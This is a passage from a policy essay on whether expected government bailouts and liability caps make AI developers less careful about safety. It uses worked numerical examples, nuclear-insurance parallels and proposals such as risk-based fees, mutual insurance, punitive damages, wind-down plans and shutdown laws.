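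However, money troubles can also make firms careless. Trout draws on a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, in which a firm can fail because of an accident or because it runs out of money. When running out of money is the more pressing danger, the firm spends even less on care than a judgment-proof firm otherwise would, because that spending makes it more likely to run out. Nancy Rose (1990) found that less profitable American airlines tended to have worse safety records.

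Suppose a safety measure costs 0.5 a year, and paying for it raises the developer's chance of running out of money by 0.4 percentage points. If the developer has 200 to lose, the measure's total expected cost is 1.3 and it is worth only 1 to the developer, so the developer skips it. If a backstop cut the developer's loss from running out of money to 50 but did not cover accidents, the total cost would fall to 0.7 and the developer would adopt the measure. If the backstop also covered accidents, the measure would be worth only 0.25, and the developer would skip it again.

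A financing backstop could therefore make a struggling developer more careful, much as a promise to protect banks from each other's failures can do for banks. Similarly, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn find in a working paper on the race to build AI as capable as people that, if only a few firms are competing, giving them more resources can improve safety because they can then invest in both safety and speed (reported by the University of Chicago Harris School, 2026).

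In practice an authority would struggle to separate the two kinds of failure. A serious accident would frighten investors, and the developer might run out of money before a court ruled on damages. Officials would then face a firm that was short of cash because it had been careless.

### The threat to switch off a dangerous model

Support meant to keep a service running weakens a different incentive, the developer's fear that officials will withdraw an unsafe model. Suppose officials discover a flaw in a model that hospitals and government agencies use every day. Until the developer fixes it, there is a 5% chance of the accident that does 1,000 of harm, an expected loss of 50. Switching the model off until then would cause its users a loss of 80, so officials leave it on.

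Leaving the model running may be the right decision once the flaw has come to light. But if a shutdown would cost the developer 40 in lost revenue, the threat of one gives it a reason to look for flaws before release, and that reason disappears if nobody believes the threat. A promise not to rescue a bank has the same problem. If a substitute cut the users' cost of a shutdown from 80 to 30, the threat would be credible again, because officials would then prefer to switch the model off.

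How easily users can switch is uncertain. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), an opinion article, points out that models lose their value within months, when newer ones appear. Customers who replace their models that often should be able to manage without any one of them. Military systems are different because of the ban on switching off AI that troops depend on. No known study examines whether developers believe threats to withdraw a model.

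### Whom a rescue would protect

Executives, founders and the investors who press them to grow decide how much testing to do. They have more reason to worry about safety if they would lose their positions and shares in a rescue. Most of the bank rescues described earlier removed senior managers and wiped out shareholders, and a rescue of an AI developer could do the same.

Schneier on Security proposes that if OpenAI and Anthropic fail, the government should turn them into national laboratories under democratic control. The public would keep the technology, but the owners would lose their companies. In the illustration they would still lose 200, so expecting this rescue would not make them less careful.

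The leaders of AI companies may care more about winning the race to build human-level AI than about money. Trout argues that they appear to believe the winner will shape humanity's future. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if the law made their companies hold $20 billion in cash against accidents. This is only a guess about two people, but if he is right, a rescue that left them in charge of a leading lab would protect what they value most, even if they lost their shares.

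Managers may also expect to leave before an accident happens. If the chance of an accident is 1% a year, an executive who plans to stay for four years has a 96% chance of leaving before one occurs, so a rescue would add little protection. Trout cites research on other dangerous industries which finds that managers neglect rare disasters for this reason, whether or not they expect public help.

### The race for market share

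Customers pay for some kinds of safety. A chatbot that invents facts is less useful, so competition pushes developers to fix the problem. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that supplies an AI model to several competing firms. The supplier is assumed to have no liability and no reputation to lose, but its customers bear the cost of accidents, so they may pay it for extra safety training. A backstop for the supplier would hardly change that arrangement.

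Customers do not pay in the same way to protect strangers, who would be the main victims of a large cyberattack or an engineered disease. Preventing such harm attracts few customers and takes staff and computing power away from work that attracts more. Trout considers this a main reason developers neglect catastrophic risks. As evidence, he cites reports that companies rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities, OpenAI's decision to disband the team working on the control of future superhuman systems, and a survey in which 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have higher priority. This evidence suggests that developers do too little, but it does not show how much of the neglect is due to competition rather than limited liability or hope of a rescue.

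Gan tries to measure the effect of competition with a model in which three labs race for a commercial prize and a catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all three. Each lab is tempted to speed up because it prefers to be paid sooner, ignores the danger it creates for the other two, and has a better chance of the prize if it finishes earlier. In the model, the labs finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on research would lengthen the race to 69 months and lower the chance to 4.1%.

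Removing the competition for the prize first closes more than 90% of the gap between those two probabilities. It closes less if the labs already take the danger to their rivals into account. The average over both orders is 65%, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. Gan took the main inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the percentages are illustrations, not estimates. He also holds safety spending fixed, so the model is better at explaining why labs rush than why they neglect safety. It does suggest that rushing would undo much of the benefit of spending more on safety. If every racing lab gave 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 53.6%.

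Actual spending on safety is harder to study. No comparable figures from developers have come to light, so nobody can say whether fiercer competition has reduced it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may lose ground to those that put speed first. It also says that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that evidence of how well these work over time is limited.

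### Why developers' own losses may not restrain them

Developers would suffer in a catastrophe too, and no rescue could make up for it. A government loan would be little comfort to an executive whose company had caused a mass-casualty attack. Expecting a financial rescue therefore probably has less effect on how carefully developers guard against the worst accidents.

The lack of a backstop is a poor reason to think that developers will be careful. In Gan's model, a catastrophe costs every lab everything and nobody rescues any of them, yet they race. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues, firms can race even if they expect the race to leave them worse off. A firm that stayed out would still suffer from a catastrophe that its rivals caused, so it may as well compete and hope to win.

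The prospect of suffering harm can restrain firms under some conditions. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that each choose at every moment how fast to develop their technology. The firms can hold each other to a safe pace without government involvement. This is more likely when the danger is greater, safety research advances faster and the firms care more about the future. Once their technology is too far ahead of what is safe, they race.

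Neither model includes a backstop, but one would probably matter in both. In Gan's model, a lab's only reason not to go faster is that it could lose its own stake, so a rescue that preserved part of the stake would weaken that restraint. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms are more likely to race when the danger is lower, and a rescue would presumably work like a reduction in the danger. The effect of a rescue could then be larger than in the accident illustration, which does not involve rival firms.

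### Optimism

People may also make careless choices because they believe the risk is small, as bankers who bought houses at the top of the market seem to have done. Trout thinks this is likely in AI because start-up founders tend to be unusually optimistic and venture capital rewards large gambles. He also argues that the company that moves fastest on AI is likely to be the one that most underestimates the danger, just as the highest bidder at an auction tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize (the winner's curse).

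Suppose the developer in the illustration thinks the risk is a tenth of what it really is. The safety measure is then worth 0.1 to the developer without a rescue and 0.025 with one. If the measure costs 0.5, the developer skips it in either case, so ruling out a rescue would not correct the mistake.

A backstop could still let the founder's mistake about the chance of an accident grow, as at banks, because guaranteed lenders have little reason to question it. But lenders without a guarantee might not correct it either, since they may know even less than the founder about that chance.

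### What nuclear power shows

American nuclear power is the closest parallel to an AI industry with limited liability, because the Price-Anderson Act caps what operators owe after an accident. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), private insurers cover about the first $500 million of losses, the nuclear companies collectively cover about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest.

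Trout (2026) writes that critical safety incidents in the industry fell by more than a factor of ten under the cap, while each plant produced more electricity. He gives much of the credit to insurers, who inspect plants and rate their safety because they pay for accidents.

But the record does not show that the liability cap was harmless. Three Mile Island happened 22 years after Congress introduced it, at a plant whose operator already had liability insurance. The companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and puts pressure on badly run ones, only after the accident. They also set up a mutual insurer whose members must belong to the institute. The cap applied before and after these changes, so it cannot explain the improvement. No group of American reactors operated without the cap, so researchers have no comparison group. With unlimited liability,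 safety might have improved faster, or the companies might have refused to build reactors at all.

Nuclear operators also had reasons to be careful that AI developers lack. A federal regulator could take away their licences, and they knew that one company's accident could ruin all of them, which is why a history of the industry calls them "hostages of each other". AI developers may face the same danger to their shared reputation, but they have not yet had an accident that made it obvious.

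Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, argues that a cap on liability need not add much moral hazard, because a firm's assets already limit what it can pay. In the illustration, a cap of 300 would make no difference to a developer with 200 to lose, while a cap of 100 would halve the value of the safety measure to 0.5. The argument fails for rich firms. If the developer had 1,000 to lose, a cap of 300 would cut the measure's value from 5 to 1.5. A cap equal to the two nuclear layers combined, about $13.5 billion, would protect Alphabet from losses it could easily pay. Trout avoids this problem by recommending a cap well above what the liable companies could afford, together with compulsory insurance.

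Terrorism insurance offers some evidence of moral hazard from a government backstop. The American government shares insurers' losses from large attacks and charges them only afterwards. Trout cites a study by Erwann Michel-Kerjan and Paul Raschky (2011), which compared American insurers with those under similar programmes in other rich countries and found signs of moral hazard among the American ones. The study examined how insurers managed their exposure, so it bears more closely on AI developers' borrowing and pace than on their accident prevention.

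### What a direct test would need

No known study directly tests whether expected support makes AI developers less careful. Counting accidents would not answer the question, because catastrophes could be too rare to reveal a difference. If five developers each had a 1% yearly chance of a catastrophe, one would happen about every 20 years, or about every 40 years if more care halved the chance.

A better test would measure care itself. Researchers could record what share of its staff and computing power each developer gives to safety, how long it tests a finished model before release, and how many of the flaws reported by outside testers it fixes before release. They would also need a change in expected support that affected some developers and not others, as when Germany's savings banks lost their guarantee. A law that capped liability only for developers above a certain size might provide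 one, as might a court ruling that struck down such a cap.

There are only a few leading AI developers, so in a study of whether an expected backstop makes them less careful, one company's change of strategy could swamp the result. A law that limited liability would probably also impose new safety rules, and researchers would have to separate the two effects. Developers that knew researchers were measuring their safety teams might enlarge those teams for show.

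An experiment could isolate how people respond to a rescue. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game in which two companies race for a prize. In each round, a company advances by 1 if it chooses safe development and by 1.5 if it chooses unsafe development. The race lasts at least five rounds and nine on average. Each unsafe choice raises the chance that the company will lose both the prize and its earlier earnings at the end.

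Researchers could add a rescue by letting some players keep three quarters of their winnings if they lose the final draw, the same proportion the rescued developer keeps in the illustration. If those players chose unsafe development more often than players with no rescue, that would support the fourth premise. The researchers could also vary the likelihood of rescue or leave players to guess it. But the players would risk only small sums of their own, so the experiment could not show how executives behave when the harm falls on strangers.

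## Commitment devices for AI developers

Several proposals already exist for limiting or replacing the backstop, so a government worried about careless AI developers need not wait for an experiment. A good proposal is one that officials will still want to follow when a developer is failing, and that affects how much safety work developers do, not only how much they borrow.

Many proposals aim only to make a refusal to rescue believable, which would achieve little by itself. In the previous section's invented example, an accident that would cause 1,000 of harm has a 1% chance of happening each year, and a safety measure halves that chance. The measure is worth 5 a year to society, 1 to a developer with 200 to lose, and 0.25 to a developer that expects a rescue to limit its loss to 50. If everyone believed the refusal, the measure's value to the developer would rise from 0.25 to 1, which closes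 only 0.75 of the 4.75 gap between its value to the developer and its value to society.

### Promises and resolutions

Promises to refuse AI bailouts have multiplied since autumn 2026. Casar and Waters introduced their House resolution on 29 October with 11 other Democrats, and Senator Adam Schiff of California planned a similar one for the Senate, according to Townhall's *Adam Schiff Just Sent AI Companies a Pretty Harsh Message* (2026). Revolving Door Project's *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026) urges Democrats to reject public money for the industry "under any circumstance".

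Casar's (2026) draft resolution lists most of the tools that officials used in 2008, including emergency loans from the Federal Reserve, the Treasury's exchange fund, capital injections and debt guarantees. The House would oppose using any of them for insolvent AI firms, or for financial firms that get into trouble by lending to them.

In the original worked example, an authority that broke its promise saved society 60, and officials would be unlikely to give that up to avoid the embarrassment of ignoring a non-binding resolution. Extending the promise to "any circumstance" doesn't make it more believable either, because that includes a crash that brings down banks and insurers, when refusing a bailout would do the most damage.

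These promises also barely cover accidents. Casar's draft mentions "exceptional regulatory support", which might include a liability shield, but only for firms facing collapse. The draft would not stop officials from relaxing rules while the industry is healthy. For example, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer write that in the summer of 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission signalled that it would exempt some data-centre debt from important requirements.

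### Letting developers go bankrupt

The Open Markets Institute, a think tank that campaigns against monopolies, argues that the harm from refusing to bail out AI companies would be bearable. It proposes putting failing companies through ordinary bankruptcy and spending public money on workers, retirees, electricity customers and insurance policyholders instead.

Its main argument is that a bankruptcy court that freezes a large bank's assets also freezes the money customers need to pay their bills, whereas freezing the assets of a chip company or an AI lab would not. These technology firms also employ relatively few people. Nvidia and Alphabet together have about 230,000 workers, fewer than General Motors alone had in 2008, and OpenAI has about 4,000. For financial firms, the institute favours "speed bankruptcy", in which ownership passes immediately from shareholders to creditors, much as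 in a bail-in.

Aid to bystanders could make a refusal believable if refusing and providing the aid together cost less than a rescue.

But aid can end up rescuing the lenders. The institute reports that insurers and pension funds have helped to pay for data centres. If the state fully compensates policyholders and pensioners for their losses, they have less reason to ask where their money goes, as was the case for Silicon Valley Bank's depositors. The institute's approach also depends on officials holding firm in a panic, and it says the question has always been whether policymakers have the necessary "resolve". Kydland and Prescott argue that good officials may break such promises even if they have resolve.

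Bankruptcy may also suit AI developers less well than the institute assumes. One reason the institute gives for not rescuing owners of AI chips is that the chips last less than ten years and lose value whenever better ones appear. But this also makes a slow bankruptcy expensive. A car factory keeps much of its value during two years in court, while a model and the chips that run it might keep very little. This favours a wind-down plan prepared in advance.

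### Charging for the backstop in advance

An authority that cannot refuse a bailout could instead charge for the protection. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) assumes that governments cannot credibly promise to abandon an essential industry or the victims of a disaster. He proposes a compulsory programme in which the state covers disaster losses and developers pay a fee for each large training run.

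As with a bank guarantee, the fee works only if it depends on how careful the developer is. Suppose again that the developer expects a rescue, so other people would bear 950 of the 1,000 in harm. The table shows what the safety measure is worth to the developer under different yearly fees.

| Fee | Without the measure | With the measure | Value of the measure to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
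| Same for everyone, whatever they do | 9.5 | 9.5 | 0.25 |
| Based on the average risk of five developers | 9.5 | 8.55 | 1.2 |
| Based on the developer's own risk | 9.5 | 4.75 | 5 |

A fee based on a developer's own risk fully corrects its incentives, even though the developer still expects a rescue. Officials do not have to refuse a rescue in the crisis, because they have already collected the fee. They are tempted to give in earlier, when developers lobby for lower fees and no accident has happened yet.

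Trout criticises the nuclear industry's old indemnity fees on these grounds. The government charged a fixed amount per unit of a plant's maximum power, so operators could lower the fee only by building a smaller reactor. His own scheme could have a similar weakness, because he recommends basing the fee on the amount of computing used in training, adjusted for more efficient methods. If two developers used the same amount, the more careful one could reduce its fee only by lowering the experts' estimate for everybody, as in the third row. He mentions individual fees as an option, but they look essential.

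Trout would spend the fees on safety research, using a formula called quadratic financing. Developers choose which projects to support, and the state tops up each project so that its total equals the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. A project that received $1 from each of four developers would end up with $16, while one that received $4 from a single developer would get no top-up. The formula directs more public money to research that many developers find useful but none would pay for alone. Developers could abuse it by secretly splitting their contributions, so the state would have to police fraud.

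### A survey that pays for honest answers

There is no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate the fee, so Trout would survey experts, including the developers, using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method the psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004.

Each expert answers a question, such as whether the chance of a certain disaster is high or low, and predicts how the others will answer. An answer scores higher when it is more common than the experts predicted. If 30% of the experts answer "high" but their predictions averaged 20%, "high" scores about 0.41 (the natural logarithm of 30/20) and "low" scores about −0.13 (the natural logarithm of 70/80). Experts also earn points for predicting accurately.

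Answering honestly improves an expert's expected score because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. An expert who has seen something alarming expects more colleagues to be alarmed than an expert who has not. The alarmed expert therefore expects the others to underestimate how many people will answer "high", which gives that answer the better expected score. This holds only if most of the others answer honestly too.

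Developers have a strong reason to lie about their risks, since lower estimates mean lower fees. Trout suggests paying more for good answers, making independent experts the large majority, and ignoring a developer's own answers when setting its individual fee. He would also fine collusion heavily and reward people who report it. But if a developer's answers affect only its rivals' fees, it may gain by exaggerating the rivals' risks.

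The more serious objection is that the method rewards experts for sincerity but cannot check whether they are right. If nearly all of them share a mistake, they will score well and the fee will be wrong. If they put every chance at a tenth of its true value, the measure would save the developer only 0.475 in fees instead of 4.75, which would weaken the incentive to adopt it. That is still more than the developer would save under a free guarantee, so uncertainty about the price is a weak reason to charge nothing.

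### Compulsory insurance through a mutual

Private insurers, rather than the state, could set the price. In his later study, Trout recommends requiring the few largest developers to insure against the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. A single specialised insurer would cover all these developers, ideally a mutual owned by the insured companies. He would not let a developer meet the requirement with an insurer it owns alone, because it would then be insuring itself.

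A single insurer has no competitors, so it has less reason to underprice risk. It could inspect its members, set conditions and refuse cover. Because members would pay for each other's accidents, each would have a reason to want the others inspected.

Pricing is as hard for insurers as for the state. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that the length of tasks AI agents can do alone doubles about every four months, so past claims soon become a poor guide to future ones. It proposes pricing cover partly on test results, as some insurers do with test break-ins to a client's computers. Tests can measure how often an agent makes ordinary mistakes, but it is much less clear that they can measure the chance of a disaster that has never happened.

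A mutual also links its members' finances. Suppose five developers each have 200, and one causes an accident that does 1,000 of harm. Together they have exactly enough to pay for it, but paying would ruin all five. Faced with the failure of the whole industry, the authority would probably rescue it or excuse it from paying. If the mutual instead took 200 from the developer at fault and collected 20 a year from each of the other four, it would need ten years to raise the remaining 800, and somebody would have to lend the victims the money in the meantime.

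Insurers may also leave the market when the public most needs them. According to the same report, insurers stopped covering terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which halted construction projects and grounded aircraft until governments stepped in. The report predicts that the worst AI risks will need a mutual insurer, catastrophe bonds (whose buyers lose their money if a specified disaster happens) and some government backstop.

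### The three layers of Price-Anderson

The Price-Anderson Act combines private insurance, a mutual guarantee and public money. Once a nuclear accident has used up the $500 million of insurance, reactor operators owe up to about $158 million for every reactor they operate, wherever the accident happened. This comes to about $15 billion in total across about 95 reactors. Beyond that, Congress has promised to review the accident and take whatever action it judges necessary to compensate the public, but the Act sets no money aside.

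The second layer has two features worth copying. Nobody pays into it until there is an accident, so nobody has to estimate the risk in advance. And a company owes no more than about $25 million per reactor in any year, a small enough sum that officials can bear to collect it. The design therefore much reduces the danger that one accident would bankrupt every company.

A few AI developers would carry much larger shares. Five companies would have to owe $3 billion each to match the nuclear industry's $15 billion. Alphabet could pay that from its cash, but a smaller developer might need a rescue. The scheme would also share the main weakness of nuclear liability, because it would give developers no reason to prevent damage beyond $15 billion. It would influence safety decisions only through the members' fear of paying for each other's accidents and any inspections they organised.

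### Punitive damages after small accidents

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes that when a smaller accident reveals a larger danger, courts add punitive damages for the catastrophe that might have happened. They would do so because a company that could never pay for a catastrophe can often pay for a lesser accident with the same cause.

Suppose the weakness that could cause the 1,000 of harm also causes a small accident, with 10 of harm, in 10% of years, and the safety measure halves both chances. Ordinary damages for small accidents make the measure worth an extra 0.5 to the developer, or 5% of 10. If courts added 80 in punitive damages for each small accident, the measure would be worth another 4. Without any rescue, the developer would then value it at 5.5, the same as its value to society.

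Weil's proposal does well on credibility. Damages move money from the developer to its victims, so awarding them costs society little, and victims have their own reasons to sue. Officials do not have to refuse a rescue or defend a fee. The court also judges an actual accident, so it has evidence that a survey lacks.

Trout has four objections. Courts have never used punitive damages in this way, and doing so might violate the constitutional right to due process. Small accidents that reliably point to large ones may be hard to find. Juries would make erratic estimates of the connection between them. And the signal to companies would be so noisy that they might prefer to invest in lawyers rather than safety.

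The second objection is the strongest. If small accidents happened in only 0.5% of years, the court would have to award 1,600, eight times what the developer owns. Even if accidents were frequent, there would be little room for larger awards. The Supreme Court indicated in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, and the 80 in the example is already eight times the compensation. Trout's third objection applies to his own programme too, since both require someone to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Punitive damages and fees could also be used together, provided that developers did not pay for the same risk twice.

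### Substitutes and wind-down plans

David Sacks ruled out a bailout because, he argued, a failed developer's customers could go elsewhere. However, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that three companies supply the models for more than 80% of business deployments. If one of the three failed, the others would need enough spare chips to serve its customers, and those customers would have to adapt software built around the failed company's model.

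A substitute is of little use if nobody has tried it, so hospitals, banks and government agencies could regularly run essential tasks on a second supplier's model, and regulators could require them to do so. This would cost money every year, but officials could then let an insolvent developer close, and they would be willing to switch off a dangerous model, as in the previous section's example.

A wind-down plan covers the period before customers can move. It would need to specify in advance who may run the model, on whose chips, with which staff, and who pays for the first few months. Another company could then run the model for a fee while the developer's shareholders lost everything and its lenders waited for the court. The plan should also specify who guards the model's files, because a company short of cash may cut its security staff, and creditors would want to sell the files to the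 highest bidder.

Officials may not follow a bank's resolution plan in a crisis, even if it was rated highly. Credit Suisse had full marks for its plan, but officials still preferred a merger. Regulators could make an AI developer's plan easier to trust by rehearsing it, for example by having another operator run the model for a small group of real users for a week.

A wind-down plan can let another operator keep the same model running if the developer goes bankrupt. If the model itself is dangerous, it should not keep running, and users need a different model as a substitute. Neither measure would work against a flaw that all the leading models share.

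The Open Markets Institute opposes, on competition grounds, letting the technology giants buy OpenAI, Anthropic or smaller cloud companies cheaply after a crash. Such sales would leave fewer substitutes in the next crisis, as the merger of UBS and Credit Suisse did. But those giants may be the only buyers with enough money and chips to keep a large model running overnight. If an authority forbids such a sale without having another operator ready, it makes a rescue more likely.

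### Losing shares and office

If officials cannot avoid rescuing a developer, they can still take away the shares and jobs of the people who chose the risk. As with banks, officials lose nothing by taking the shares, and a developer that expects to lose them has as much reason to be careful as one that expects no rescue.

Founders who care more about winning the AI race than about money would also have to lose their positions in a bailout. The rescue law would have to remove them automatically, because officials who needed the model to keep running would be afraid of losing the people who understood it. Engineers and safety staff could stay, and the law could require the removed executives to help with the handover before receiving any remaining pay.

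Casar would also make senior executives pay penalties and return their gains, including anything they bought with the money, such as yachts and survival bunkers. His draft limits this to people found to have taken excessive risks, broken their duties to the company or acted unlawfully. Prosecutors would struggle to prove that a risk was excessive if the rest of the industry was taking it too.

A clawback should also reach people who have left. If it applied for ten years after an executive's four-year stay, the chance of an accident happening while the executive was still subject to it would rise from about 4% to about 13%. Even then, it would at most restore the incentives that a believable refusal to bail out the developer would create, and it would add nothing to the incentives of a developer with too little to lose.

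### Safety rules

If refusal is not believable and prices are hard to set, an authority can require the safety measure directly. In the accident example, a rule would work even though the measure costs 3 and the developer values it at 0.25. Officials would have to know that the measure exists and check that developers use it.

The European Union has the strongest powers now in force. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, test models, and ask a company to restrict or withdraw a model. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

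Fines are easier to impose than withdrawals because they cost Europeans nothing. Withdrawing a widely used American model would hurt European firms that depend on it, so the threat to withdraw it is more believable when substitutes exist. But European officials have less reason than American ones to protect the developer's owners. No known case has tested the power to withdraw a model.

Illinois law requires outside audits of developers of the most advanced models. Audits take place before any crisis, so officials have little reason to abandon them when a developer gets into trouble. The law is more vulnerable to Congress. The FRONTIER Act, as Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July 2026, would bar states from imposing new duties on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure, and would replace the state laws with federal ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted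 Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Trahan's outline of 19 November would instead keep stricter state laws, but she had not yet published the text.

The FRONTIER Act would also let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if there is an "imminent catastrophic risk", with civil or criminal penalties for disobeying, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The power would cover training a model as well as selling it. But a secretary would be using it while the evidence was disputed, knowing that a suspension would cause losses.

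A separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would make developers keep the ability to shut down their systems and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. A company that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day. OpenAI's revenue was about $55 million a day at the end of 2025 and has grown since, so the penalty alone might not make a developer stop. The bill also covers only incidents that occur outside structured testing and involve systems a company offers to others. The attack on Hugging Face, which prompted the bill, began inside a test with a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have covered it.

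Neither bill had become law by the end of November 2026. Even in the new Congress, Democrats will lack the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. President Trump has called the idea that AI will take over the world a "hoax".

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to a voluntary accord under which the companies would have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety. The Associated Press headline was *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), and Common Dreams quotes critics who called the accord "as dangerous as it is absurd". The accord resembles an audit law, but no court can enforce it. A company that dropped its auditor would lose some goodwill, and the government could overlook this without consequence to itself.

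### A developer's own broken pledge

AI developers also have trouble keeping promises. In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, pledged to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, but it dropped the pledge in February 2026. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) reports that under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) attributes the change to a desire to keep development from slowing.

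Anthropic's pledge failed much as a no-bailout promise does. It was easy to announce and could reassure customers and staff. Keeping it would have been hard just when rivals were close, and Anthropic could change it without anyone else's consent. New information may also have contributed, but it was foreseeable in 2023 that rivals might catch up.

The company has since slowed down without a pledge. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He still called stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable". WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he also asked for laws to block the training or release of models whose safety had not kept pace with their abilities. Such a law would also bind the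 company's rivals, at least in the United States, which would remove the main reason for breaking the pledge.

Outsiders cannot easily check a voluntary delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule and that the company alone decides when the delay ends. Its writer still believes something was delayed, because Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in its prospectus in October, and a false statement there carries legal risk. A developer could make a future pledge more believable by also putting it in documents where a false statement lets investors sue. But this may not deter a developer from breaking a safety pledge, because investors would sue over lost money and the breach might make them money.

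### Catastrophes that nobody could pay for

All of the financial devices depend on somebody surviving to pay. Trout notes that governments, too, are judgment-proof against existential risks, the disasters that could destroy humanity. After such a disaster, no court could award damages, no mutual could collect from its members and no treasury could honour a guarantee. Promising to refuse a bailout would not deter developers from taking these risks either, because no state would be left to bail them out.

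A fee that the developer pays before training can still influence its decision, because the developer loses the money whatever happens next. But the right fee could be far more than the developer has. If a training run had a 0.1% chance of causing 1,000,000 in harm, the fee would be 1,000, and the developer in the example has only 200. Charging that fee would amount to forbidding the run, which a government that accepted the estimate could do directly.
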